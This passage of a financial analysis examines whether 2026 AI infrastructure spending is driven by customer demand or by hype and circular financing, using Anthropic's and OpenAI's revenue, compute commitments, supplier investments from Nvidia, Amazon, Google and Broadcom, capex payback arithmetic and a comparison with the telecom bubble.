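Growth had already slowed to about 48 percent at the end of 2025 before rising sharply again, so one slow quarter doesn't prove that demand is running out. But this time the dollars added also fell, which didn't happen in 2025. Nolan reported that price cuts and discounts took away about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, growth would have been about 52 percent, so they explain only a small part of the slowdown.

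The customer figures are the strongest sign that people find the product useful. In the year to September 2026, the number of Anthropic customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900. Rijo reports that about 250 of them pay more than $10 million. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent, meaning that existing customers were paying roughly nine times as much as the same group had paid a year earlier. Companies might sign up for a trial because AI is fashionable, but fashion is a less convincing explanation for that much growth in their spending.

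Anthropic's compute costs fell from $2.51 to 48 cents per dollar of revenue, and had already reached about $1.50 by the end of 2025. Over the year to the second quarter of 2026, its revenue grew by 1,368 percent and its compute costs by 300 percent. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports the company's own explanation that revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity it had committed to in advance. New customers were using capacity that Anthropic was paying for anyway.

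That kind of gain ends when the machines are fully used. In the third quarter Anthropic had to rent extra compute at high prices, and its compute cost went back up to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. It spent about $4.3 billion more on compute than in the second quarter and earned $5.4 billion more in revenue, so each extra dollar of revenue came with about 80 cents of extra compute. Some of that compute went to research, and Anthropic expects long-term capacity to be cheaper. Still, 80 cents may be a better estimate than 48 cents of what fast growth costs when chips are scarce.

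Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, which relays Reuters' reading of the draft prospectus. The company lost about $1.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, made $974 million in the second and lost $567 million in the third. Without a $2 billion non-cash donation charge, it would have made about $1.4 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic prefers an adjusted figure that leaves out donations and pay in shares. By that measure, its profit was 19 percent of revenue in the second quarter and 15 percent in the third. Pay in shares is a real cost to shareholders, so Anthropic's true profitability probably lies between the two measures.

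The cash figures also look good. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that Anthropic had free cash flow of about $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026, with $3.93 billion generated by operations and only $482 million in capex. But capex was so low because other companies had bought the machines it uses. Tully notes that Anthropic now plans to buy some of its own chips, so free cash flow will become a harder test to pass.

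### The $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's operating loss in the first half of 2026 was $693 million, but its net loss was $80.7 billion, one of the largest half-year losses any company has ever recorded. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, attributes about $72.4 billion of the net loss to the rising value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Parekh attributes another $8.8 billion to related agreements for selling notes.

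A simplified example shows how success can produce such a loss. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and can convert the loan into 1 percent of its shares. When the company is worth $100 billion, those shares are worth $1 billion. If its value rises to $900 billion, they are worth $9 billion. The company now owes the investor something worth $9 billion, so its accountants raise the debt by $8 billion and record an $8 billion loss. No cash leaves the company. The other shareholders bear a cost, because they have given away a 1 percent stake for much less than it is now worth, but the loss is unrelated to whether customers pay enough to cover the cost of serving them.

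### How secure Anthropic's revenue is

Anthropic depends heavily on a few customers and on a few companies that sell its products. Two customers provided 12 percent of its revenue each in 2025, and its five largest provided about a quarter in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of its revenue in those nine months came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon and Google, which also compete with Anthropic, handled 47 percent of its sales in 2025, up from 11 percent in 2023, and Reuters calculated that they kept about 16 cents of each dollar.

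Most of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract. According to its draft prospectus, about $3.8 billion of its 2025 revenue came from customers who pay for what they use and $789 million from subscriptions. Usage can fall as quickly as it rose, but much of the compute bill is fixed. Kahn (2026) emphasizes this mismatch in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic also estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage rules, and it presumably can't keep all of them.

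Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus to expect slower growth: "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates." It adds that it cannot promise any growth at all. It attributes its past growth to early adoption, a young market and customers' rapid initial expansion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) also points to competition from OpenAI and from cheaper models, many of them Chinese.

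Anthropic's compute commitments leave little room for a long pause. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. If revenue stayed at October's annualized rate of $81 billion, those payments would take 87 cents of each dollar. To match the third quarter's 58 cents, Anthropic would need revenue of about $122 billion over the year, or 50 percent more than October's rate. That growth would be slow for Anthropic but extraordinary for almost any other company of its size.

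### OpenAI's revenue and losses

OpenAI's record fits the demand explanation less well. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up almost 50 percent from $6.7 billion in the second. It had grown only 18 percent the quarter before. Bloomberg credited the recovery to new models, aggressive price cuts and a bigger push into AI agents. Forlini reports that OpenAI now earns more from businesses than from consumers and has signed up 100,000 advertisers for ChatGPT.

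The adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. It fell from 150 to 109 percent of revenue, which is progress, but OpenAI still added more costs than revenue compared with the previous quarter. Adjusted costs rose by about $4.1 billion and revenue by $3.3 billion, or $1.24 of cost for each new dollar of revenue. Including stock-based compensation, the operating loss was about $13.5 billion. On that basis, OpenAI spent $2.35 for each dollar of revenue, down from $2.60 in 2025, when its operating loss was $20.92 billion, according to capefearadvisors.

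OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80 percent more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. These figures come from *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information. The company also expects revenue to triple, from $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027. Burn plus revenue roughly measures the cash going out, which would rise from $80 billion in 2026 to $145 billion in 2027. If revenue only doubled and the spending went ahead as planned, OpenAI would burn $75 billion in 2027 instead of $40 billion.

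The evidence that spending follows paying demand is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Anthropic's customers now cover nearly all its costs, including research, so its revenue can plausibly explain much of its spending. OpenAI's customers cover less than half of its costs. Its spending is based on a forecast of demand, and others have to fund the difference until that demand arrives. A company that expects its revenue to triple may be right to build ahead of it, but its revenue so far can't confirm that.

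### Why the revenue figures conflict

Journalists have published figures for OpenAI's revenue that differ by a factor of two. Most are probably correct, but they cover different periods, and some count sales through partners differently.

| Lab | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10 billion | Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | $35 billion | Expected revenue for all of 2026 |
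| OpenAI | $50 billion | Annualized revenue at the end of September, on its own accounting method |
| OpenAI | $70 billion | The September figure restated on Anthropic's method |
| OpenAI | about $70 billion | Its forecast of annualized revenue at the end of 2026 |
| Anthropic | $17 billion | Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | $71 billion | Annualized revenue at the end of September |
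| Anthropic | $81 billion | Annualized revenue at the end of October |

Most of the difference between quarterly and annualized revenue is timing. Ehsan calculates that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to about $68 billion over a year. At October's rate, the figure is $81 billion. The gap was proportionally wider in 2025. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of that year at $9 billion, almost twice what it had earned over the year. As a forecast, the $9 billion was far too low, since Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the next nine months. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, told Bloomberg that he compared relying on annualized revenue to studying a kindergartner's report card.

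OpenAI's forecasts of $35 billion in revenue for 2026 and an annualized $70 billion by December don't quite fit together. Its revenue for the first three quarters was roughly $22.4 billion, so the full-year forecast leaves $12.6 billion for the fourth, hardly more than it would bring in if revenue stayed at September's rate. A steady climb to the December forecast would produce about $15 billion, so either the full-year forecast is too low or the December one is too high.

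The labs also disagree about how to book sales through cloud companies. Anthropic uses gross accounting and OpenAI uses net accounting. The right choice depends on who controls the service and is responsible for delivering it. Reuters reported that OpenAI has told investors and employees that Anthropic's approach inflates revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic says that it is the main party to the sale and is following established rules.

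Gross and net accounting give the same profit but change the ratios people compare. If a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $16 and the lab spends $40 on compute, the lab makes $44 before other costs under either method. With gross accounting, revenue is $100, so the profit is 44 percent of revenue and compute costs 40 cents per revenue dollar. With net accounting, revenue is $84, so the profit is 52 percent of revenue and compute costs 48 cents per revenue dollar.

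Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the widely reported annualized figure of $70 billion for September came from an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue for investors who wanted to compare it with Anthropic's. If OpenAI keeps 20 cents of each dollar its partners collect in sales, the $20 billion difference between the restated and original figures implies that partners sell about $25 billion a year and pass on $5 billion. Counting only Anthropic's share of sales made through cloud companies would lower its revenue by only about 8 percent, because those companies keep a much smaller cut.

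The labs therefore look almost level at the end of September if both are counted by Anthropic's method, and Anthropic looks well ahead if both are counted by OpenAI's. The second comparison is probably closer to the truth. A partner that keeps 80 cents of each dollar probably runs the model on its own machines and pays for them, so counting its whole sale as OpenAI's revenue would be generous. Investors who tried to convert the figures told Bloomberg that they didn't have enough information to do it precisely.

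### How much revenue would repay the spending

For capex to pay off, the yearly revenue it brings in must cover three costs: depreciation, the running costs of the equipment, and a return for the people who supplied the money. If K is the capex, L the life of the equipment in years and r the yearly return investors require, the condition is

revenue − operating costs ≥ K/L + r·K.

The midpoint of Fitzgerald's estimate for the four main hyperscalers' 2026 capex is $730 billion. Depreciated over six years, that is about $122 billion a year. A 10 percent return adds $73 billion, so the spending has to bring in about $195 billion a year, not counting operating costs. If electricity, staff and other running costs took 30 percent of revenue, the companies would need about $278 billion in revenue a year from this spending.

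This method is somewhat strict, because it charges the return on the full $730 billion every year even though the company gradually gets its money back. A loan of $730 billion at 10 percent, repaid in six equal yearly payments, would cost about $168 billion a year. But $195 billion is easier to calculate and leaves some margin for machines that stand idle at first.

The table shows how many billions of dollars the investment must bring in each year, before operating costs, to earn a 10 percent return. That amount depends heavily on how long the chips last and what share of capex is for AI.

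| Life of the equipment | All capex is for AI | 75% is for AI | 50% is for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 316 | 237 | 158 |
| 4 years | 256 | 192 | 128 |
| 6 years | 195 | 146 | 97 |
| 10 years | 146 | 110 | 73 |

Buildings outlast chips, so it is unrealistic to assume a single life for everything. If 65 percent of the money goes to servers that last six years and 35 percent to buildings that last 20, the requirement is $165 billion. If the servers last only three years, it rises to $244 billion. If AI's share of the spending is lower, income from Amazon's warehouse operations or ordinary cloud customers has to cover the rest.

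These sums cover one year's capital spending, and the companies expect to spend again next year. If they spent $730 billion every year on equipment with a six-year life, they would eventually need about $1 trillion a year before operating costs.

The three big cloud businesses are adding about $157 billion in revenue a year, a little over half of the $278 billion that the 2026 budget would need. That growth came largely from machines bought with earlier, smaller budgets, so it should speed up as new capacity opens. Some of the return will also come from other businesses, such as advertising at Meta and Alphabet. A demand optimist can reasonably expect 2026's spending to pay off, but only if growth continues for several years and the chips stay useful.

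Google Cloud comes closest to passing the test already. Its quarterly operating income has risen by $7.5 billion, or $30 billion a year. Alphabet's capex over the past 12 months can't have been more than about $206 billion, because the latest quarter's $51.4 billion was a record. A 10 percent return on that would be at most $21 billion, less than the increase in profit. However, depreciation on the new equipment will eventually reach as much as $34 billion a year, and only part of it has been recorded so far. Google Cloud will need much more revenue from that equipment to keep the increase in profit above the 10 percent return.

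The labs' customers ultimately have to pay a large part of the bill. If OpenAI met its $105 billion revenue forecast for 2027, Anthropic stayed at October's $81 billion annual rate, and both spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, their customers would be funding about $108 billion of compute a year. Some of that would go to suppliers other than the four hyperscalers. Even the full $108 billion is less than 40 percent of $278 billion, so ordinary businesses and the hyperscalers' own products would have to bring in most of the rest.

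### Cheap prices and rivalry

Customers may be buying so much AI because it is cheap. If investors are covering part of the cost, some of this demand will disappear when the investors stop. In its simplest form, this worry is fairly weak for Anthropic, which in the first half of 2026 charged customers more than five times the cost of the compute used to serve them. But Anthropic needs the difference to pay for research, and it would probably lose customers if it stopped releasing better models.

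The worry is more serious for OpenAI, which cut prices while its losses exceeded its revenue. Lower prices also make usage grow faster than revenue, and companies need chips to serve that usage. If OpenAI's average price had fallen by a third while revenue rose by half, customers would have used 2.25 times as much. Forlini cites a report that software engineers are moving to OpenAI's models because of its price cuts. Anthropic has responded with cuts and discounts of its own. Demand for AI in general may therefore be solid even if neither lab can count on selling AI at a comfortable profit. Jonathan Tower, who runs the venture firm Catapult, told Forlini that AI could be the most consequential technology of our lifetime and still produce spectacular investment losses.

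Even a queue of customers is partly a result of pricing, since the supplier could raise its prices until the queue disappeared. Existing contracts may prevent that, or the supplier may want to keep customers' goodwill. It may also fear that customers would move to a rival and stay there, in which case competition is partly responsible for the shortage.

Real demand doesn't rule out a race. Today's demand directly explains only the compute that serves customers, which is the smaller part of Anthropic's bill. The rest is mostly for research, and a lab with no rivals would surely do some research but might do it more slowly. The cloud companies have a stronger case that their spending follows demand, because they have signed contracts. But some of their largest orders come from labs, and if the labs are racing, orders driven by the race would look like ordinary customer demand to Microsoft or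 Amazon. Ehsan notes that Amazon's and Alphabet's investments in Anthropic also make it hard to tell how much of their cloud demand would exist without those investments.

### What to expect if customers are driving the spending

The demand explanation makes predictions that the coming quarters can test, and the evidence on them so far is mixed.

- Cloud companies should build when their own orders grow and cut back when those orders shrink, whatever their rivals do. Microsoft's backlog has grown slowly since the end of 2025, so its next budgets will be informative.
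- New capacity should fill soon after it opens, without a fall in the price of renting it. Google Cloud's rising profit margin fits this.
- A lab whose sales slow should become more careful about new commitments. Anthropic's growth fell sharply in the third quarter, but its reported commitments still rose from $895.4 billion on November 2 to $900.9 billion in a later filing. The jump in October's revenue may have justified the increase.
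- When compute is short, paying customers should come before research. Alphabet's practice of giving frontier development first call on its chips counts against this, as does the large research share of Anthropic's compute.
- Customers should mostly stay when discounts end.
- Labs should pay for more of their spending out of revenue as they grow. Anthropic already does. OpenAI expects only a small fall in its cash burn in 2027 even if its revenue triples.
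- If one lab failed, its customers should move to the others, and the total use of compute should fall only briefly.

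## The case that hype and circular finance drive the spending

Some of the cloud companies' largest orders come from AI labs, which get some of their money from cloud companies and chip makers. This loop is what most worries people who think AI is a bubble. They argue that investors pay too much for AI companies because they expect someone else to pay even more, and that suppliers fund their own customers to keep orders growing. In their view, the labs can then buy more compute than their users will ever pay for, and each purchase looks like a sign of strong demand.

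Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a cloud company investing in an AI lab wants the lab to spend more on infrastructure, because it collects that spending as revenue. An ordinary venture investor presses a young company to spend less. Heavy spending then helps justify a higher valuation in the next funding round, whose investors start from the last round's price. Grogan's main example is Amazon, whose $8 billion investment in Anthropic had a reported value of $60.6 billion by February 2026. Amazon estimated that value with its own models because the shares had no market price.

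But other investors also helped set Anthropic's price. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the investment firm ICONIQ led the September 2025 round at a $183 billion valuation, and GIC and Coatue led the February 2026 round at $380 billion. Customers were also still willing to pay for frontier models after March 2026, when Grogan thought that free models had made them a commodity and that the labs' valuations would collapse. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $14 billion that February to $81 billion in October.

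### A circular deal on paper

In a circular deal, a supplier funds a customer that spends the money, directly or through others, on the supplier's products. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of shares in a lab. The lab adds $2 billion from its own customers and pays a cloud company $12 billion for computing capacity. The cloud company spends $9 billion on the chip maker's chips, which cost $2 billion to make, and $1 billion on electricity and staff. The table shows these payments in billions of dollars and treats them as simultaneous, though they would be years apart.

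| | Lab | Cloud company | Chip maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2 | 12 | 9 |
| Money from selling shares | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Spending on the lab's shares | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Spending on compute or chips | −12 | −9 | 0 |
| Other costs | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Change in cash | 0 | 2 | −3 |

The three companies record $23 billion of revenue, but only $2 billion of it came from outside customers. Those customers supplied a sixth of the lab's money, so they ultimately funded only about $1.5 billion of the chip maker's $9 billion in sales. The chip maker records a $7 billion profit on the full $9 billion even though its bank balance falls by $3 billion, because buying shares doesn't count as an expense.

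Nobody in this example has broken a rule. The chips exist, and the shares may be worth far more than $10 billion someday. The chip maker has in effect paid $3 billion in cash for the shares, because most of its money came back and the chips were cheap to make. A seller with high profit margins can therefore find such a deal attractive even if it has doubts about the lab. If the lab fails, the chip maker has given away most of the chips.

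By this test, circular financing matters much less for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because Anthropic's revenue nearly covers its costs, while OpenAI's covers less than half of its own.

### OpenAI and its suppliers

In September 2025, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI opened 10 gigawatts of data centers with Nvidia chips. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. According to NeoFeed, Nvidia would make ten payments of $10 billion each in return for shares. If each gigawatt had brought Nvidia $30 billion in sales, Nvidia's investment would have covered a third of those sales.

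The companies never completed that plan. By December 2025 they still hadn't signed, and Nvidia had warned investors that it might never make the investment (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the $100 billion was "never a commitment" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says*, 2026). Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reports that Nvidia bought a $30 billion stake instead.

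Nvidia then moved from buying shares to guaranteeing its partners' obligations. In July, Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) reported that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion for an OpenAI data center in Ohio. The deal Nvidia signed in August capped its payments at $105 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Smaller guarantees for other partners raise the maximum to $118 billion. Nvidia had paid nothing under these guarantees by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026), but they take effect only gradually as the projects are built.

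A guarantee costs Nvidia nothing unless someone else fails to pay. It lets lenders finance a project they might have refused on OpenAI's credit alone. It can therefore support more chip sales than a share purchase of the same expected cost, and investors may not see the cost until the project is in trouble.

In October 2025 AMD, Nvidia's main rival in this kind of chip, gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns them in stages as it deploys up to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and as AMD's share price reaches certain targets. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026. The last price target is $600, which would make the 160 million shares worth $96 billion. The warrants work like a discount on the chips that AMD's other shareholders pay for, since their stakes shrink.

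Oracle signed a $300 billion contract to supply OpenAI with compute in September 2025, according to Itdaily's *Nvidia won't invest $100 billion in OpenAI after all* (2026). The contract reportedly runs for about five years, which would mean $60 billion a year, while OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026. As in the table, the money moves in a circle, with Nvidia funding OpenAI, OpenAI paying Oracle, and Oracle buying Nvidia's chips. Oracle has to buy the machines before OpenAI pays for them. In November 2026 it was going ahead with a $20 billion fundraising plan despite doubts about its financial exposure, The Straits Times reported.

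Microsoft is OpenAI's oldest large backer and had invested about $13 billion by Grogan's count. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, so Microsoft probably received more from OpenAI that year than it had invested in total. When the two companies revised their agreement in October 2025, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft kept a stake of about 27 percent but gave up its right to match other cloud companies' offers for OpenAI's business.

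### Anthropic and its suppliers

Amazon invested its first $8 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024. In April 2026 it paid another $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more. Zinner explains that Anthropic receives the promised money in $5 billion installments as it reaches milestones for compute capacity under its contracts with Amazon. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Amazon had invested $18 billion by the autumn, so it has probably paid the first installment. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion in older, interest-free loans to Anthropic, which it can recover by paying Anthropic less under some of their other agreements.

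Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and promised up to $20 billion more through 2030. Anthropic had drawn none of the additional money by the end of June. To get it, Anthropic must meet revenue targets and conditions in some of its compute contracts. Amazon provides money as Anthropic takes more of what Amazon sells, while Google also requires Anthropic to show that customers are paying it, which makes Google's deal less circular. But if Anthropic misses its revenue targets, it might lose access to Google's additional money when it needs it most.

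In November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia promised up to $10 billion. At the same time, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity, twice their combined maximum investment. By November 2026, Anthropic's minimum spending commitment to Microsoft had grown to $44.9 billion.

Broadcom's deal is the most plainly circular. The company leases systems built on Google's TPU chips to Anthropic and will accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes, which are promises to pay later. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Anthropic can use the notes only for this rent and cannot draw them as cash. Interest is normally 9 percent a year, and Broadcom adds it to the debt every quarter. At that rate, if Anthropic put off $1 billion of rent for five years, it would owe $1.56 billion. Broadcom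 would have a tenant but would receive no cash for the deferred rent until the notes fell due.

*Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment, describes a roughly $36 billion debt deal that Apollo and Blackstone arranged for a separate company, which buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom backs the safer part of the debt by covering some of the loss if the used chips are worth less than expected. The structure was reportedly meant to keep the debt off Anthropic's balance sheet.

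Even so, suppliers provided only a minority of Anthropic's money. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had invested about $38 billion by the end of June, if Microsoft and Nvidia paid everything they promised and not counting Google's investments before 2026. That is about 27 percent of the $141.1 billion Anthropic had raised. Broadcom, Google and Amazon had offered another $77 billion in financing by the October filing, which is less than a tenth of Anthropic's total commitments.

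### Who Anthropic has promised to pay

The table divides the $900.9 billion of compute commitments and leases among suppliers. Most of its figures come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and from Zinner's account of the same filing. The Broadcom figure is from Parekh.

| Supplier | Amount ($ billions) | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about 161 | Five-year leases of TPU systems |
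| Google Cloud | at least 121.3 | Minimum spending through July 2033, whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
| SpaceX | up to 120.5 | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after early 2027 |
| Amazon | at least 110.0 | Minimum spending through April 2036, whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
| Nscale and Lambda | up to about 86 | Contracts with two smaller cloud companies |
| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | Minimum spending through mid-2033, but Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
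| Google and other TPU suppliers | 125–150 | Estimate for 2028–2031 that depends on delivery and pricing |

Without the last row, these contracts add up to about $644 billion. Other leases and purchases make up the remaining quarter or so of the total and may include some of the later TPU capacity.

The $120.5 billion headline value of Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX is far more than Anthropic may have to pay. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, which it expects in December 2026. If it gave notice as early as possible, the last contract would end around June 2027, and it would owe at most about $22 billion from December onward, less than a fifth of the headline value. Its minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft are much firmer, and Sean calculates that they average about $34 billion a year.

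Anthropic made many of these commitments before it had the revenue to match. 龙 reports that its noncancelable hosting and compute purchases came to $54.6 billion at the end of 2025, and that its long-term commitments had passed $417 billion by early 2026. Those long-term commitments were then about 30 times its annualized revenue. By the autumn, commitments had roughly doubled but annualized revenue had grown almost sixfold, so the ratio fell to about 11. If hype had driven the commitments, revenue would probably not have grown so quickly. But 11 times annualized revenue is still a large commitment, even with payments spread over two decades.

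Anthropic's promises to pay rent also allow other companies to borrow money for the machines and buildings it leases. By the end of June 2026, it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). If Anthropic couldn't pay, many of the losses would fall on those companies and their lenders.

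The cloud companies whose marketplaces bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue can also see its prices and contract terms. This gives them power over Anthropic, but it doesn't make the sales circular, because most of the money comes from businesses that buy Claude through the marketplaces. A measure of outside demand should exclude what Amazon, Google and Microsoft buy for their own use.

### What counts as a bubble

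Calling AI a bubble is a claim about prices, so it needs some idea of what the right price would be. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, use a standard definition in which an asset's price P has two parts:

P = F + B

F is the fundamental value, meaning the cash that investors expect the asset to produce, discounted for time and risk. B is the bubble. It will never pay out any cash, so investors hold it only because they expect to sell it to someone else. In the simplest case, with a constant required return r, today's bubble must satisfy

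B today = (expected B next year) / (1 + r).

A bubble can grow very fast even when everyone knows that it might burst. Suppose a share costs $100, of which $60 is fundamental value and $40 is bubble, and investors want a 10 percent return. They must expect the bubble to be worth $44 next year. If they also think there is a 20 percent chance that it will burst and become worthless, it has to reach $55 if it survives, because 80 percent of $55 is $44. After five years of such growth it would be worth about $197, but it has only a 33 percent chance of lasting that long.

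Estimating the fundamental value, F, is the hard part. Wang and Chen measure the gap as the logarithm of the price minus the logarithm of estimated F. If one analyst thinks the $100 share is worth $90, the gap is 0.11, and if another thinks it is worth $60, the gap is 0.51. They may disagree only about how fast profits will grow. Statistical tests can search past prices for periods of explosive growth, but a share price would also grow this way if the company's prospects suddenly improved.

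Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some places. They judge each layer of the industry separately.

| Layer | Support for current prices | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Strong revenue and profit, helped by scarcity | Orders depend on other companies' spending |
| Large cloud companies | Strong finances and many other businesses | Spending may outrun revenue from AI |
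| Data center projects | Contracts for capacity | Power shortages and uncertainty about how long equipment stays useful |
| Frontier labs | Fast revenue growth | Circular funding and optimistic profit assumptions |
| AI applications | Growing adoption | Thin profits and products that are easy to copy |

The study is mostly a framework for combining valuation models, price tests, measures of sentiment and calculations of how quickly capex pays for itself. It describes how researchers could apply these methods but doesn't run the full set of tests, so its verdict on each layer is an informed judgment based on figures published by May 2026.

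Circular finance also makes it hard to judge the layers separately. Nvidia's revenue supports its share price, but some of that revenue comes from labs whose funding may depend on inflated prices. If those prices fell, the labs would have less to spend and Nvidia's fundamental value would fall too. An analyst quoted in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) calls Nvidia "double exposed" to a slowdown, because it could lose sales and its investments could lose value.

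### The telecom comparison

Circular finance has gone badly before. In the late 1990s, telecommunications equipment makers lent money to new phone and internet companies, which spent it on the lenders' equipment. By September 2000, Lucent, one of the largest equipment makers, had promised about $8.1 billion in customer loans and guarantees, or roughly a quarter of a year's revenue. It had agreed to lend as much as $2 billion to Winstar, a young carrier that went bankrupt in April 2001. Lucent's annual revenue fell from about $34 billion in 2000 to about $12 billion in 2002 as the whole industry cut back on equipment purchases. Bad loans were only part of Lucent's trouble, since customers who had never borrowed from it also bought less.

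Nvidia's exposure is similar in relative size. Wang and Chen put its revenue at $81.6 billion for the quarter that ended in April 2026. At that rate, the $118 billion ceiling on its guarantees is about 36 percent of a year's revenue, though the percentage is lower now because sales have grown. Nvidia also bought $58.1 billion of AI companies' stock in nine months, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier. Even if all that money had come back as chip orders, it would have paid for at most about 24 percent of Nvidia's sales in those months. Some of it surely went to salaries, electricity and other suppliers, so the stock purchases alone can't explain most of Nvidia's revenue.

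Nvidia is in some ways safer than Lucent was. It earns far more on each sale, and it can't lose more on the shares it buys in other companies than it paid for them. Anthropic's revenue nearly covers its costs, which was true of few of the new telecom companies. But about 89 percent of Nvidia's possible guarantee payments relate to OpenAI, which still spends more than twice its revenue. Lucent spread its loans over many carriers, although that didn't help much when they all ran into trouble at once.

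### Are machines standing idle?

Much of the fiber-optic cable that telecom companies laid in the 1990s went unused for years. If AI companies are overbuilding in the same way, cloud companies should have servers they can't rent out, and rental prices should fall. Short-term prices should fall furthest, because an owner with idle machines will take almost any offer that covers the cost of electricity.

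The clearest price evidence from late 2026 points to a shortage of compute rather than a glut. The expensive short-term compute that Rijo reported made up about half of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter. If its price was 50 percent above the long-term price, about $1.7 billion of the $5 billion spent on it was the extra cost of getting compute quickly, more than Anthropic's operating loss for the quarter. Microsoft was also waiting for capacity from outside suppliers. This evidence comes from a few very large buyers, so demand could still be weak for older chips or for data centers in inconvenient places.

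Reports of falling prices or unsold machines don't necessarily show a glut. A chip's rental price can fall because a newer chip does the same work for less, even if every machine is busy. Servers can also sit in a warehouse because a data center has no power yet. Idle machines that are installed and ready to run would be much stronger evidence.

*Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*, by four Microsoft researchers (St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues, 2026), observes that the price of using AI models of any given ability, as distinct from the price of renting chips, keeps falling. If costs don't fall as quickly, each machine earns less over its life. Nvidia has also agreed to buy capacity that CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, can't sell to anyone else, in a deal Fortune (2025) valued at $6.3 billion. That agreement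 could hide a glut for a while, and large payments under it would be a warning sign.

### Circular deals as moves in a race

Suppliers have a good reason to fund customers even if nobody is being misled. A leading lab may buy hundreds of billions of dollars of compute and write its software for whichever chips it uses most. AMD's warrants make sense as a way to break into a market that Nvidia dominates. Google and Broadcom can use Anthropic to show that TPUs work for outside customers, and Amazon can do the same for its Trainium chips.

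Funding a lab can also be cheaper than cutting prices. Suppose a chip maker sells $300 billion of chips a year, including $30 billion to one lab. A one-third price cut for all customers would cost it $100 billion. Investing $10 billion in the lab helps that customer just as much, and the chip maker gets shares in return. If its rivals make similar offers to other labs, every supplier may end up with more risk and about the same market share.

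According to Fintool, Huang called criticism of Nvidia's further $2 billion investment in CoreWeave "completely ridiculous", arguing that Nvidia supplies only a small part of the money such companies have to raise. That is a fair answer for a share purchase of that size, but a weaker one for a guarantee of up to $105 billion, which may decide whether a project gets built.

The terms of a deal can help show whether a supplier is trying to beat its rivals or only trying to keep its sales up.

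A supplier that wants to beat its rivals has more reason to seek exclusivity, or at least a large share of the customer's business, than one that only wants higher sales this year. Exclusivity has become rare. Microsoft gave up its special rights over OpenAI's compute, and Forlini reports that Anthropic's software can divide work among Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips. Suppliers now seem to ask for large minimum purchases instead, which is consistent with a race for customers that no supplier can have to itself.

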